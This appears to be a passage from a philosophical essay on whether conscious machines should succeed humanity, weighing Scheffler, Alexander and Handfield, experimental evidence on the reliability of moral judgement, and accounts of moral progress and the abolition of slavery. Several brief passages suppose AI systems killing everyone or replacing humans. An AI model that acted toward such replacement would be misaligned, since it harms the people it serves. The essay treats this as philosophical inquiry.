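The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. In a passage that Torres quotes, he lists things that would vanish with humanity, including graceful dancing, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes. Someone who values these things has a reason to want humanity to continue, even without believing that humanity as a whole has behaved well.

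According to Torres, Scheffler also thinks that if people knew extinction was imminent, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. Adam Kirsch says people's projects would become "absurd" if they knew the species would disappear in fifty years. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis of Kirsch's book on the revolt against humanity, argues that making extinction a goal would be worse still, since people would have to keep society running until the end without believing in its future.

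A machine successor would remove some of this absurdity. A mathematician might be content for machines to prove the theorem she had worked on all her life, and machines could run the hospitals in which the last humans grew old. But a cure for a human disease is no use to machines. Someone who has spent her life teaching children Welsh may not feel that a machine fluent in Welsh has continued her work, because she wanted a community of people to speak it. The more people's projects are tied to human lives, the more strongly Scheffler's argument supports preserving humanity.

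Handfield, an Australian philosopher, argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he thinks they will eventually favour hastening extinction. Later generations could then face a tragic conflict between their duties to each other and an impartial duty to let the species die out. However, any generation that expected to be the last would have its own attachments and projects, and therefore its own reasons to continue the species.

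### What successors would need

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander (2024), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two ways human dominance could end. In one, humans and machines live together for a time, and then machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They remember their human ancestors fondly and have political quarrels, monuments and art of their own. In the other, a machine without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander thinks the likely outcome lies between the two, and he asks what would make it acceptable.

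He puts consciousness first, saying that erasing it from the universe might be a total loss. If all information processing involves consciousness, any machine able to outcompete people will be at least as conscious as they are. But consciousness may occur in only a few kinds of information processing, and an intelligent machine might not be conscious. He would also like any machines that replace people to be distinct individuals, and he is not sure whether many copies of one model working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind.

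The successors should also care about art, science and philosophy. Almost any machine would study physics, because it is useful for almost any goal. But music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and engineers who optimised a machine for a single purpose might remove anything like it.

Alexander does not expect people to avoid the problem by merging with machines. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, human players working with computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time anyone could truly merge a brain with an AI, the result would be worse than the AI by itself.

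Torres describes other losses that suggest further requirements for the successors. They would have to act for moral reasons, or the universe might lose its only moral agents. They would also have to remember humanity. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had already died, because no one would be left to remember them. Machines that kept human history and cared about it could prevent that. They could also finish some of humanity's unfinished business, such as a complete theory of the universe, but they could not bring about peace and prosperity among human beings who no longer existed.

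Machines could meet all these requirements and still not satisfy everyone. Most people would not exchange their families for cleverer, kinder ones, and some opponents of succession feel the same way about humanity. Successionists can reply that people also have strong instincts to hurt their enemies, and that having an instinct is no reason to approve of it. But people who think carefully about their love for their families usually approve of it, whereas many are ashamed of wanting to hurt people.

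Some people who reject replacement would accept a very gradual transformation in which each generation came from the one before and endorsed what it was becoming, even if the eventual descendants differed from people today as much as any machine would. These people care about continuity and consent as well as about what the successors are like. Cohen could perhaps accept such a transformation too, if humanity remained what it was through the changes, as his college did.

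Alexander tests his feelings by imagining a fleet of aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than humans, and they have hopes and dreams, but he still thinks people should fight them. He appeals to the basic rights to life, liberty and property, and adds that beings who would kill humanity are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept successors that did not want to replace people by force. This requirement protects living people, as McMahan's constraint does, but it leaves open whether they should agree to be the last humans.

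### Harm to others and the chance of error

Critics such as Benatar can grant that humanity has final value and still say that the harm it does outweighs that value. Neither Cohen nor Frick can rule this out by definition. Cohen held that justice always overrides his conservative bias, and if animals can be victims of injustice, factory farming is a very large injustice. Bader adds that Cohen never says what to do about existing things that are bad. If people should cherish valuable things because they exist, perhaps they should be equally eager to remove harmful ones.

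But harm can outweigh the value of a thing without justifying its destruction. If a cathedral's drains poisoned a river, the town would have to stop the poisoning even at great expense, but it would have no reason to demolish the cathedral if it could mend the drains. So the case for ending humanity, like May's argument, depends on whether people will change. Pugh and colleagues point out that conserving one thing can require changing another. They describe a husband who takes a drug to reduce his envy so that he can save his marriage. Similarly, someone who wanted to keep humanity could give up some of the faults that Cohen was willing to keep.

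Another objection is that people may be wrong to think that humanity has final value. They have believed many false things about whose lives matter, usually in their own favour, and evolution would probably have made them value their own kind whether or not it deserved it. Frick claims that humanity is valuable apart from anyone's attachment to it, as does Cohen when he writes about particular value, and people could be mistaken about that. Scheffler's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it relies only on the fact that people care about things that depend on humanity's survival. People can misjudge what they would care about after more thought, but they are unlikely to be wrong that they love their children or want their work to outlast them.

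The arguments safest from error are also the most vulnerable to changes in what people care about. Scheffler's and Quigley's reasons would weaken if future people came to care more about machines than about having descendants. Frick could still say that those people were giving up something precious, but that claim holds only if the judgement that humanity has final value is correct.

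## How reliable human moral judgement is

The claims that humanity has final value and that machines deserve its place are both moral judgements. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the American philosopher Evan Williams (not Bernard Williams) gives two reasons to think that such judgements can be terribly wrong without anyone noticing. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, such as slavery or the Holocaust. He thinks his own society is probably committing one now.

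### Two arguments for an unnoticed catastrophe

Evan Williams first argues from history. Nearly every past society oppressed some group for no good reason, started unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners, and he suspects that many of the people responsible thought they were in the right. The Romans were proud of abolishing human sacrifice, but they crucified people and kept slaves. People today are in a similar position, because they can see how much their values have improved but not how much improvement is still needed. Americans of his parents' generation grew up taking racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it would be naive to assume it is that lucky.

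This argument is about bad judgement more than bad conduct, since it concerns people who lived by their principles. But some of their mistakes were about facts. Williams compares an antisemite who thought genocide was a just punishment for rejecting Jesus with one who thought all Jews belonged to a conspiracy against civilisation. He considers them about equally guilty, but only the first man's mistake was moral. Better information might have corrected the second man's mistake.

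Williams admits that his view of how sincere past wrongdoers were is largely an impression, since he is not a historian. His argument also relies on present-day moral judgement, because he has to trust the modern verdict on slavery to count Rome as a failure. It therefore cannot show that human moral judgement is worthless, but it does suggest that people who are right about many things can overlook an enormous wrong.

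His second argument is that a society can go wrong in many separate ways. It could be mistaken about who matters morally, how to punish, or what it owes the world's poor or future generations. Often it could err in either direction. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has permitted the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If fetuses don't matter morally, about a million women a year may be disrupting their lives to continue accidental pregnancies because their culture has wrongly taught them that they should. And if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is also a catastrophe.

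Small chances of error add up. Suppose a society faces ten independent moral questions and has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each. Its chance of being right on all ten is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, so it will probably get at least one wrong. Williams uses 15 questions and 95 per cent confidence, which gives about a 46 per cent chance of making no mistakes.

These figures change if the errors are not independent. If a single flaw would make all ten answers wrong, and without it all ten would be right, the chance of no mistake rises to 90 per cent. If only one of the errors can occur, the ten chances of 10 per cent add up to 100 per cent, so one mistake is certain. Williams points out that some errors do exclude one another, since a society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. Other errors probably occur together. For example, people who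 wrongly dismissed animal suffering would make mistakes about farming, medical experiments and wild animals.

The average number of mistakes is one in all these cases, because it is ten times 10 per cent. When errors share a cause, a society is more likely to make none, but if it does go wrong, it goes wrong about many things.

The total also depends on how someone counts the questions. Splitting a question about animals into questions about pigs, hens and fish lengthens the list without making society any worse at ethics. More importantly, both arguments estimate the chance of at least one enormous error, whereas reliability is the proportion of verdicts that are correct. A doctor who treats thousands of patients will probably make a grave mistake at some point, even if she is right about almost all of them.

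Bentham's Bulldog, who wants to hand the most important decisions to machines, praises Williams's paper in a post also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. He thinks factory farming is such a catastrophe. By his own account, people often ignore their own judgement about meat, so at least part of this catastrophe comes from bad conduct rather than bad judgement.

### Changing the order and the wording

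Psychologists can test moral judgement without knowing the right answers. They change something that should make no difference and see whether people's verdicts change. If people approve of an act under one description and condemn it under an equivalent one, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

Early experiments of this kind mostly tested people with no training in philosophy. Some philosophers replied that experts would do better, an argument known as the "expertise defence" (described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*). Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) tested this argument by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the comparison groups'.

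In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then gave philosophers a better chance to resist. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to judge versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In Push, someone pushes a hiker into its path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

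Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, participants rated Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Among people who judged Push and Switch, 24 per cent gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did so when Push came first.

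Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and the instructions asked them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This group took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected.

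Some of this effect may come from learning, since thinking about Push can make someone notice that diverting the boxcar also kills a person who would otherwise have lived. But the order of the cases should not change a careful judge's conclusions once they have considered both, and people's conclusions still depended on which case they had seen first.

The same participants showed an even larger effect of wording. They read about a disaster that would kill hundreds of people and chose between a programme certain to save some of them and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent preferred the gamble when the description gave the number of deaths, but only 32 per cent did when it gave the number of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

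The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that this may be reasonable, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would probably know that the numbers were exact. They also found that when a wording came second, people's answers moved towards those given to the opposite wording when that one came first. If Mandel were right, each wording should have had the same effect in either position.

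Effects are typically smaller than this. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same outcomes. In experiments that showed each description to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results. If people were evenly divided on a question, an effect of 0.22 would mean that about 54 per cent favoured an option under one description and 46 per cent under the other.

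Wording may change the minds of more than 8 per cent of people. A comparison of two groups cannot show how many individuals would change their minds, because some may switch in each direction and cancel one another out. McDonald and colleagues criticise Joanna Demaree-Cotton for making a similar inference in an earlier analysis, when she estimated that about 80 per cent of moral intuitions are unaffected by framing.

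The philosopher Joshua May also thinks that framing changes only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) dispute his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* and argue that effects of that size would still be a problem. An error rate that hardly matters when friends argue about a broken promise could be unacceptable when people are deciding whether humanity should continue.

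### Obedience despite better judgement

People often cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale as evidence of human moral weakness. In the first version he published, in 1963, he told 40 men that they were helping with research on learning. Their task was to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 went all the way to 450 volts.

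Many of the men who obeyed in Milgram's experiment sweated, trembled and asked to stop. When Milgram described the experiment to people who had not taken part, they said they would refuse to go on. Nearly everyone could therefore tell what was right when they were not involved, and the men's distress suggests that many of them could tell during the experiment too. If so, the experiment mainly shows that people can act badly even when their judgement is sound, unlike the trolley experiments, which show that judgement itself is unstable.

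Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's unpublished records in 2020 and found that participants who thought the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. Milgram's figure of 65 per cent therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger when told to. Still, the result was not simply a product of the 1960s. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, 70 per cent of participants were willing to continue after the victim first demanded to be let out. Burger stopped them at that point for ethical reasons.

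Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer another explanation, which is that many participants obeyed because they identified with the scientist and believed the research was worthwhile. If they are right, those participants misjudged what science could justify, and their conduct is evidence of bad judgement after all. Such participants are a closer parallel to engineers who believe that building humanity's successors is a noble cause.

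### Evolution and moral truth

The philosopher Sharon Street raised a more general doubt in 2006. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, because ancestors who cared for their children and returned favours left more descendants. Street argues against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and she offers realists two options.

Moral realists, who believe that some moral truths are independent of what people value, can say that evolution had nothing to do with these truths. In that case, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to them, and most moral beliefs are probably false. Realists can instead say that evolution favoured people who could detect moral truths. Street replies that a simpler biological explanation is that certain values led people to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether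 or not the values were true.

She concludes that realism is false. She thinks moral truths depend on what people value, so evolution has not prevented people from knowing them. On that view, people who carefully considered all their values and still wanted humanity to survive would not be mistaken. The argument casts doubt on their judgement only if moral truth is independent of their values.

Philosophers such as David Enoch give the best-known realist reply. Enoch supposes that survival is generally good. Evolution gave people values that promoted survival, so those values should often match the moral truth even though evolution did not select them for being true. Street objects that Enoch assumes a moral truth to show that people can know moral truths. Enoch's defenders answer that every basic way of forming beliefs faces the same difficulty, since nobody can check their eyesight without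 eventually trusting one of their senses.

That answer may be enough for morality in general, but it gives little help in deciding whether conscious machines should replace humans. Enoch needs to assume only that survival is usually good, which would be true of conscious machines as well as humans. Anyone who assumed that human survival in particular is good would be assuming the point in dispute.

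The evolutionary argument doesn't clearly favour successionists either. Natural selection explains love of one's children and loyalty to a small group better than it explains concern for eight billion strangers, so someone who wants the whole species to survive is not simply expressing an instinct. And if evolution makes moral beliefs suspect, it also casts doubt on the belief that happiness is good, which Shiller's argument for replacing humanity with happier machines depends on.

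### Stable verdicts and shared ones

Not every irrelevant influence changes people's moral judgements. In *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished tests of whether disgust at something unrelated, such as a bad smell or a dirty room, makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly, as psychologists once thought. The average effect was only 0.11 standard deviations, and it disappeared when they corrected for publication bias.

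The trolley experiments also showed considerable stability in moral judgement. On average, participants rated Push worse than Switch whichever came first, and only 2 per cent of all participants thought using the switch was worse than pushing or dropping someone. Order affected their ratings of Switch, a case on which thoughtful people disagree, much more than their ratings of Push. Cases that philosophers invented because they were hard are a poor basis for estimating the reliability of all moral judgement.

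Cultures also broadly agree. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged trolley cases. In every country people found it more acceptable to divert the trolley than to push someone in front of it, though countries differed in how many people approved of each. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues studied ethnographic records from 60 societies and found that people almost always considered it good to help relatives, return favours, be brave and respect property.

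Agreement is evidence of reliability only if people reached it for good reasons. Many societies once agreed that slavery was acceptable. Societies that praise helping and fairness may still disagree about who is entitled to help and fair treatment, and many of the errors that Evan Williams fears concern this question.

Voting can make a group's judgement more or less reliable than that of its members. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about as often. A large vote therefore corrects scattered mistakes, but it makes a wrong result more likely when most voters share a prejudice, as humans might when voting on human survival.

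Talking before voting does not always help. In Colorado in 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from a liberal city and a conservative one discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Most groups were like-minded, and their members' opinions became more extreme and more uniform. But when James Fishkin and colleagues brought together about 500 American voters of different political views in 2019, with balanced briefing papers and trained moderators, opinions on several divisive issues moved closer together. Neither study could show whose opinions were correct, but mixed groups at least expose people to objections that their friends would not raise.

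### Asking people about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. The researchers then tested Parfit's claim that killing the last few people would be a far greater loss than killing everyone else. Parfit had expected most people to disagree.

Researchers randomly divided 1,251 British people into five groups. One group of 257 ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

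Other participants read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe killed nobody but left people unable to have children. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, any survivors would have a very long and happy future without war or crime. The researchers repeated all the versions with 855 Americans, and two of them with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

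| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47 | 29 | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – |
| Wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad more than tripled when they were told how good the future would be. That does not show bad judgement, because extinction would destroy more if the future were going to be wonderful. It is more troubling that the share doubled when participants were only reminded that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived and would have none if everyone died, which they could have worked out for themselves. Many people who answered the original question had apparently not thought about the future at all.

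Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focused on the victims' suffering. The answers about zebras support this. Participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad for zebras than for humans. This doesn't mean that they cared more about zebras, since they were comparing two differences, not rating how bad each outcome was. But it is evidence against a simple bias towards humans, because if people were exaggerating the importance of their own species' survival, one would expect more of them to find human extinction uniquely bad.

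In the British and American samples, people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. More thought might therefore strengthen the case for preserving humanity, but the test measures a habit of thinking, and people who do well on it may differ from others in many ways. Most people who had made preventing extinction their chief cause also found it uniquely bad, without any reminder. They had thought about the question more than others, but they had also chosen the cause because they held this view.

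The percentages leave out anyone who did not rank the three outcomes in the expected order. They made up 17 per cent of the British participants who answered the original question and about a third of the Oxford students. Some of them may have thought extinction better than the survival of a ruined world, which would make them the people most sympathetic to Benatar.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that most people think extinction would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad if humanity died out within about a century, 6 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The researchers, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, did not ask again whether extinction was uniquely bad.

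Coleman and colleagues did find other signs that people's opinions do not fit together well. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. In another, people ranked it sixth out of eight issues, below healthcare and homelessness. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent when people first answered the same question about the death of one city. Neither this extra question nor a short course on weighing probabilities against consequences changed how people ranked extinction against other issues. These rankings may have stayed the same only because they had little connection with people's reasons.

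None of these experiments tested what people think about humanity being replaced. Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants imagined a painful catastrophe that killed everyone, and in Schubert and colleagues' version about sterility, humanity had no successors. People who think it would be bad for humanity to die in a war might answer differently if they expected kind and happy machines to take our place.

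### Familiar wrongs and unprecedented choices

People are most likely to judge well when they have seen many similar cases, when the victims can complain, and when mistakes have visible results. Someone who betrays a friend usually learns how it affected the friend. Familiarity alone is not enough. Slaveholders saw slavery every day, but they had power over the people who could have corrected them and a strong interest in not listening.

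Nobody has experience of choosing a successor to humanity. The people who would have been born cannot complain, and if the choice is a mistake, there may be no human beings left to notice. The choice also depends on questions in population ethics, such as whether creating happy beings makes the world better. Bentham's Bulldog notes that specialists have failed to settle these questions. Ordinary people's confidence about them deserves less trust than their confidence that murder is wrong.

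A plan for machines to kill everyone would still be easy to judge, because it would be mass murder. The plan in which births stop and the last human dies in comfort is much harder to judge, because it avoids most of the wrongs people have learned to recognise. Those who call it a terrible loss are relying on judgement nobody has been able to test, and so are the engineers who say the machines would make up for it.

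## Whether moral progress shows that humanity corrects its errors

A judge who is often wrong may still deserve trust if she finds and corrects her mistakes. Almost everyone once accepted slavery, judicial torture and the execution of witches, and almost everyone now condemns them. If people reliably make such corrections, their present mistakes are a weaker reason to distrust them with the future.

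Moral progress is improvement in moral beliefs, conduct or institutions. Beliefs about slavery improved when people came to think that nobody may own another person. Conduct improved when fewer people kept slaves, and institutions improved when courts stopped treating people as property. These changes do not always happen together. As Dietrich points out, slavery is illegal in every country, yet people still widely practise it. Burglary may also fall because locks get better, without any change in what burglars believe.

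Improvements in how people behave are evidence against the charge that they behave badly, but only improvements in their moral beliefs are evidence against the charge that they judge badly. Neither does much to counter the charge that humans are biased because they have a stake in the question, since someone can extend her concern from her tribe to all human beings and still favour her own species.

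### Measuring the past by present standards

People who say that morality has improved are judging by the standards they hold now, which makes the claim partly circular. Suppose moral opinion drifted at random, like a walker who tosses a coin to choose the direction of each step. The walker's typical distance from the start grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so anyone looking back from the final position will usually find the earliest positions furthest away. A generation that takes its own position to be correct would therefore see history as progress towards the truth, even if nothing had guided the change. A slaveholder brought to the present could likewise use his own standards to argue that morals had collapsed.

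The argument for moral progress is less circular when reformers use standards that their opponents already accept. American colonists who demanded liberty from Britain while keeping slaves failed by their own principles. Defenders of slavery also relied on claims about the abilities of Africans that can be shown to be false without appealing to modern values. But this kind of criticism only works on errors that conflict with something else people believe, so someone who consistently believed in natural hierarchy could escape it.

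### Huemer on convergence

The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that the pattern of moral change is evidence of progress. Over the last few centuries, people in many countries have turned against slavery, torture, conquest, racial segregation and the exclusion of women from politics. Huemer argues that random drift would not produce this pattern, because the changes all fit one outlook, equal respect for persons, and they have gone in the same direction for centuries and reached nearly every society.

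He also thinks they happened too fast for biological evolution to explain. Segregation laws ended in the United States in the 1960s, and nothing suggests that racists then began having fewer children than other people. He explains the changes by arguing that liberal values are true and that people have a limited ability to recognise moral truths. This is a reply to evolutionary doubts such as Street's.

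In Huemer's account, some people at any time are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice slightly more of what is wrong, though none of them needs to see the whole truth. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but against tolerating atheists. Later reformers could start from his position and go further. Huemer expects reformers to win in the long run because they tend to be more rational and more influential than their opponents.

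The history of slavery is doubtful evidence that humanity corrects its errors. Aristotle was as reflective as anyone, yet Huemer himself notes that Aristotle saw nothing wrong with making war to capture slaves. In Britain, many sugar planters were rich and sat in Parliament.

The agreement between countries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach it independently. In the nineteenth century Britain used its navy, treaties and empire to make other governments give up the slave trade.

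In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that the world seems to have shifted towards liberal values. He argues that this history is easier to explain if no moral truths exist independently of people's minds. In that case, the shift could still be progress by people's own considered values, but it would not show that they had discovered any such truths.

The trend has also not continued on every issue. Huemer wrote that democracy seemed poised to take over the globe. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies.

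### Kitcher on solving problems

The philosopher Philip Kitcher tries to avoid the circle by explaining moral progress without any prior idea of moral truth. Kitcher (2012) compares morality to transport. Faster vehicles solved one problem but created others, such as traffic, which later inventions had to deal with. Transport has progressed by solving such problems, even though there is no perfect transport system for it to move towards.

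Kitcher thinks that morality began as a remedy for "altruism failures", occasions when people in small bands ignored each other's needs and conflict followed. He counts a moral change as progress when it helps morality serve this function, or later functions that grew out of it, more fully. One of his examples is the reform of an early rule of retaliation. Under the old rule, a man who killed another man's child was punished by the death of his own child. Later, the killer himself was punished.

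Kitcher supports his account with the story of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whose employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it but felt "afflicted in his mind". He became confident that slavery was wrong only after long discussion with other Quakers and arguments with defenders of slavery. Kitcher contrasts this with Röntgen's discovery of X-rays, in which Röntgen saw something new when a screen glowed. Thousands of Woolman's contemporaries had seen the same kind of sale and felt nothing, and Woolman could not tell from the feeling alone that his reaction was the right one.

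The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects in *The open ended normativity of the ethical* that Kitcher sometimes describes the function of morality as remedying altruism failures to avoid the social problems they cause, and sometimes as just remedying them. If the purpose is to avoid trouble, masters who crushed every slave revolt would also have solved the problem. But if the purpose is to respond to the slaves' needs whether or not they can cause trouble, Kitcher seems to be relying on a moral standard after all.

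Kitcher's later book, *Moral Progress* (2021), sets out how people could correct errors more systematically. *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (Kellogg, 2022) lists the steps. A situation calls for inquiry if someone resents that accepted morality permits it. People should then look for a solution that everyone affected, or someone representing them, would endorse in a well-informed and sympathetic conversation. A change counts as progress if it would survive an endless series of such solutions.

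One of the book's commentators replied that much moral progress has come from oppressed people seizing power, not from conversation. Kellogg finds both explanations incomplete and thinks conflict can change people's habits. For example, American women entered the workforce in large numbers during the First World War, which weakened the claim that they were too fragile for public life.

Kitcher says that ethical progress may be very rare, and he does not claim that humanity often corrects its errors. In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) doubt that there will be as much long-term progress as his theory requires.

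### A fixed limit or a response to danger

Dietrich accepts that societies improve, but he thinks that evolution limits how far they can go and that people are unlikely to improve much more. He says that education and a good upbringing obviously don't overcome human selfishness. He also complains that progress is slow, since whole societies still considered slavery perfectly decent 150 years before he wrote.

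In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Russell Powell suggest a rival theory. They think hostility to outsiders develops when people detect signs that other groups may attack them, infect them or compete with them for resources, and weakens in safer conditions, so that people can extend their concern further. They compare this to some species of water flea, which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while they are developing. Growing this armour would waste energy if there were no predators. Because hostility changes by degrees, they say a dial may be a better image than a switch.

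They argue that rigid hostility to outsiders would have harmed early humans, who traded over long distances, married into other groups and formed alliances. They admit that the evidence about early societies is indirect, but their case against a fixed limit requires only that people have a flexible capacity for moral concern, however they acquired it. *The Inclusivist Anomaly and the Limits of Evolutionary Explanation*, another chapter of their book, adds that the morality of many people today is far more inclusive than one would expect from natural selection alone.

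If Dietrich is right, abuse, racism and violence should persist at substantial levels however people live, and improvement should plateau. Buchanan and Powell's account implies that concern for outsiders should grow in safe and prosperous societies and shrink when danger returns, or when people merely believe it has. This gives some leaders a reason to spread that belief. In *Précis*, Buchanan (2020) describes how tribal thinking turns political disputes into supreme emergencies in which ordinary moral limits no longer apply.

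Huemer rejects a theory like Buchanan and Powell's on the grounds that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure, yet oppressed others. Buchanan and Powell could answer that aristocrats lived among armed rivals and feared revolt. They also claim to have found only some of the necessary conditions for progress, so on their view safety does not guarantee it. That protects the theory from Huemer's example, but also means that a safe and cruel society would not refute it.

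The theory also partly supports Dietrich's view. If concern for outsiders depends on safety, it may fail when the outsiders need it most. It may also fail in a dispute about humanity's future, because people who felt that machines threatened their survival would find it hard to judge fairly what they owed those machines.

Buchanan and Powell, in *Is Evolved Human Nature an Obstacle to Moral Progress?*, count a morality as fully inclusive only if it rejects limits on moral standing based on species as well as race and nationality. Such a morality would have to include conscious machines if they existed. A successionist might present the replacement of humanity as the next step in moral progress, but including machines would not require humans to die out, just as accepting women as political equals did not require men to die out.

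Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, add that special concern for family, friends and community is part of a good life. They suspect that some of the economic and political forces that widened people's sympathies also damaged these ties. On their view, someone who keeps a particular loyalty to human beings has not necessarily fallen behind moral progress.

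### How Britain came to abolish slavery

The abolition of slavery is the best-known case of moral correction. Africans resisted slavery from the start, on ships and on plantations. Some Quakers in Pennsylvania protested it in 1688, and over the next century John Woolman and others persuaded American Quakers to give up their slaves. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to end the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson gathered evidence from sailors, Olaudah Equiano published an account of his life in slavery, and hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions.

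Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833, soon after a huge revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica, it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The government paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had owned. Both persuasion and force helped end British slavery. Force played a much larger part in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people rose in 1791, defeated the armies sent against them and founded Haiti in 1804.

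The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), asks why the British campaign against the slave trade began when it did. Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. He argues that the American War of Independence made slavery a test of national character. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to show that they and their country were virtuous. He thinks abolition would have been harder if Britain had kept its American colonies, because slaveholders there would have joined forces with those in the Caribbean.

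If Brown is right, much of what changed in the 1780s was conduct. People who already judged slavery to be wrong began to act against it, partly out of concern for their own reputation.

### Whether abolition was likely

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses Brown's history to argue that abolition could easily have failed to happen. He thinks it quite possible that slavery would still be legal and widespread today if a few events had gone differently. If he is right, one of the greatest corrections in history was partly luck, which weakens the case for trusting humanity to correct its errors.

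An older explanation makes abolition look more predictable. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because slavery had become less useful to British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years. These findings make it hard to see abolition as a way of saving money.

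Economic change could have helped in other ways. The historian Thomas Haskell argued that long-distance trade taught people to consider the distant effects of their actions, which made them feel responsible for suffering far away. Brownstein and Kelly doubt that British abolitionism succeeded as suddenly as it can seem. They think it relied on laws, norms and institutions that thousands of years of cultural change had prepared. Huemer asks whether slavery could have ended everywhere by coincidence, though Britain's pressure on other countries partly explains why it did.

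A rough calculation suggests that conditions mattered. Written laws about slaves appeared about 4,000 years ago, roughly 150 generations before the London committee. Suppose each generation had the same independent chance of starting a movement that would end slavery. If that chance had been 10 per cent, the probability that all 150 generations would fail to start one would be 0.9<sup>150</sup>, or less than one in a million. If the chance had been 2 per cent, that probability would still be only about 5 per cent. So either the chance was tiny throughout, or something raised it in the eighteenth century.

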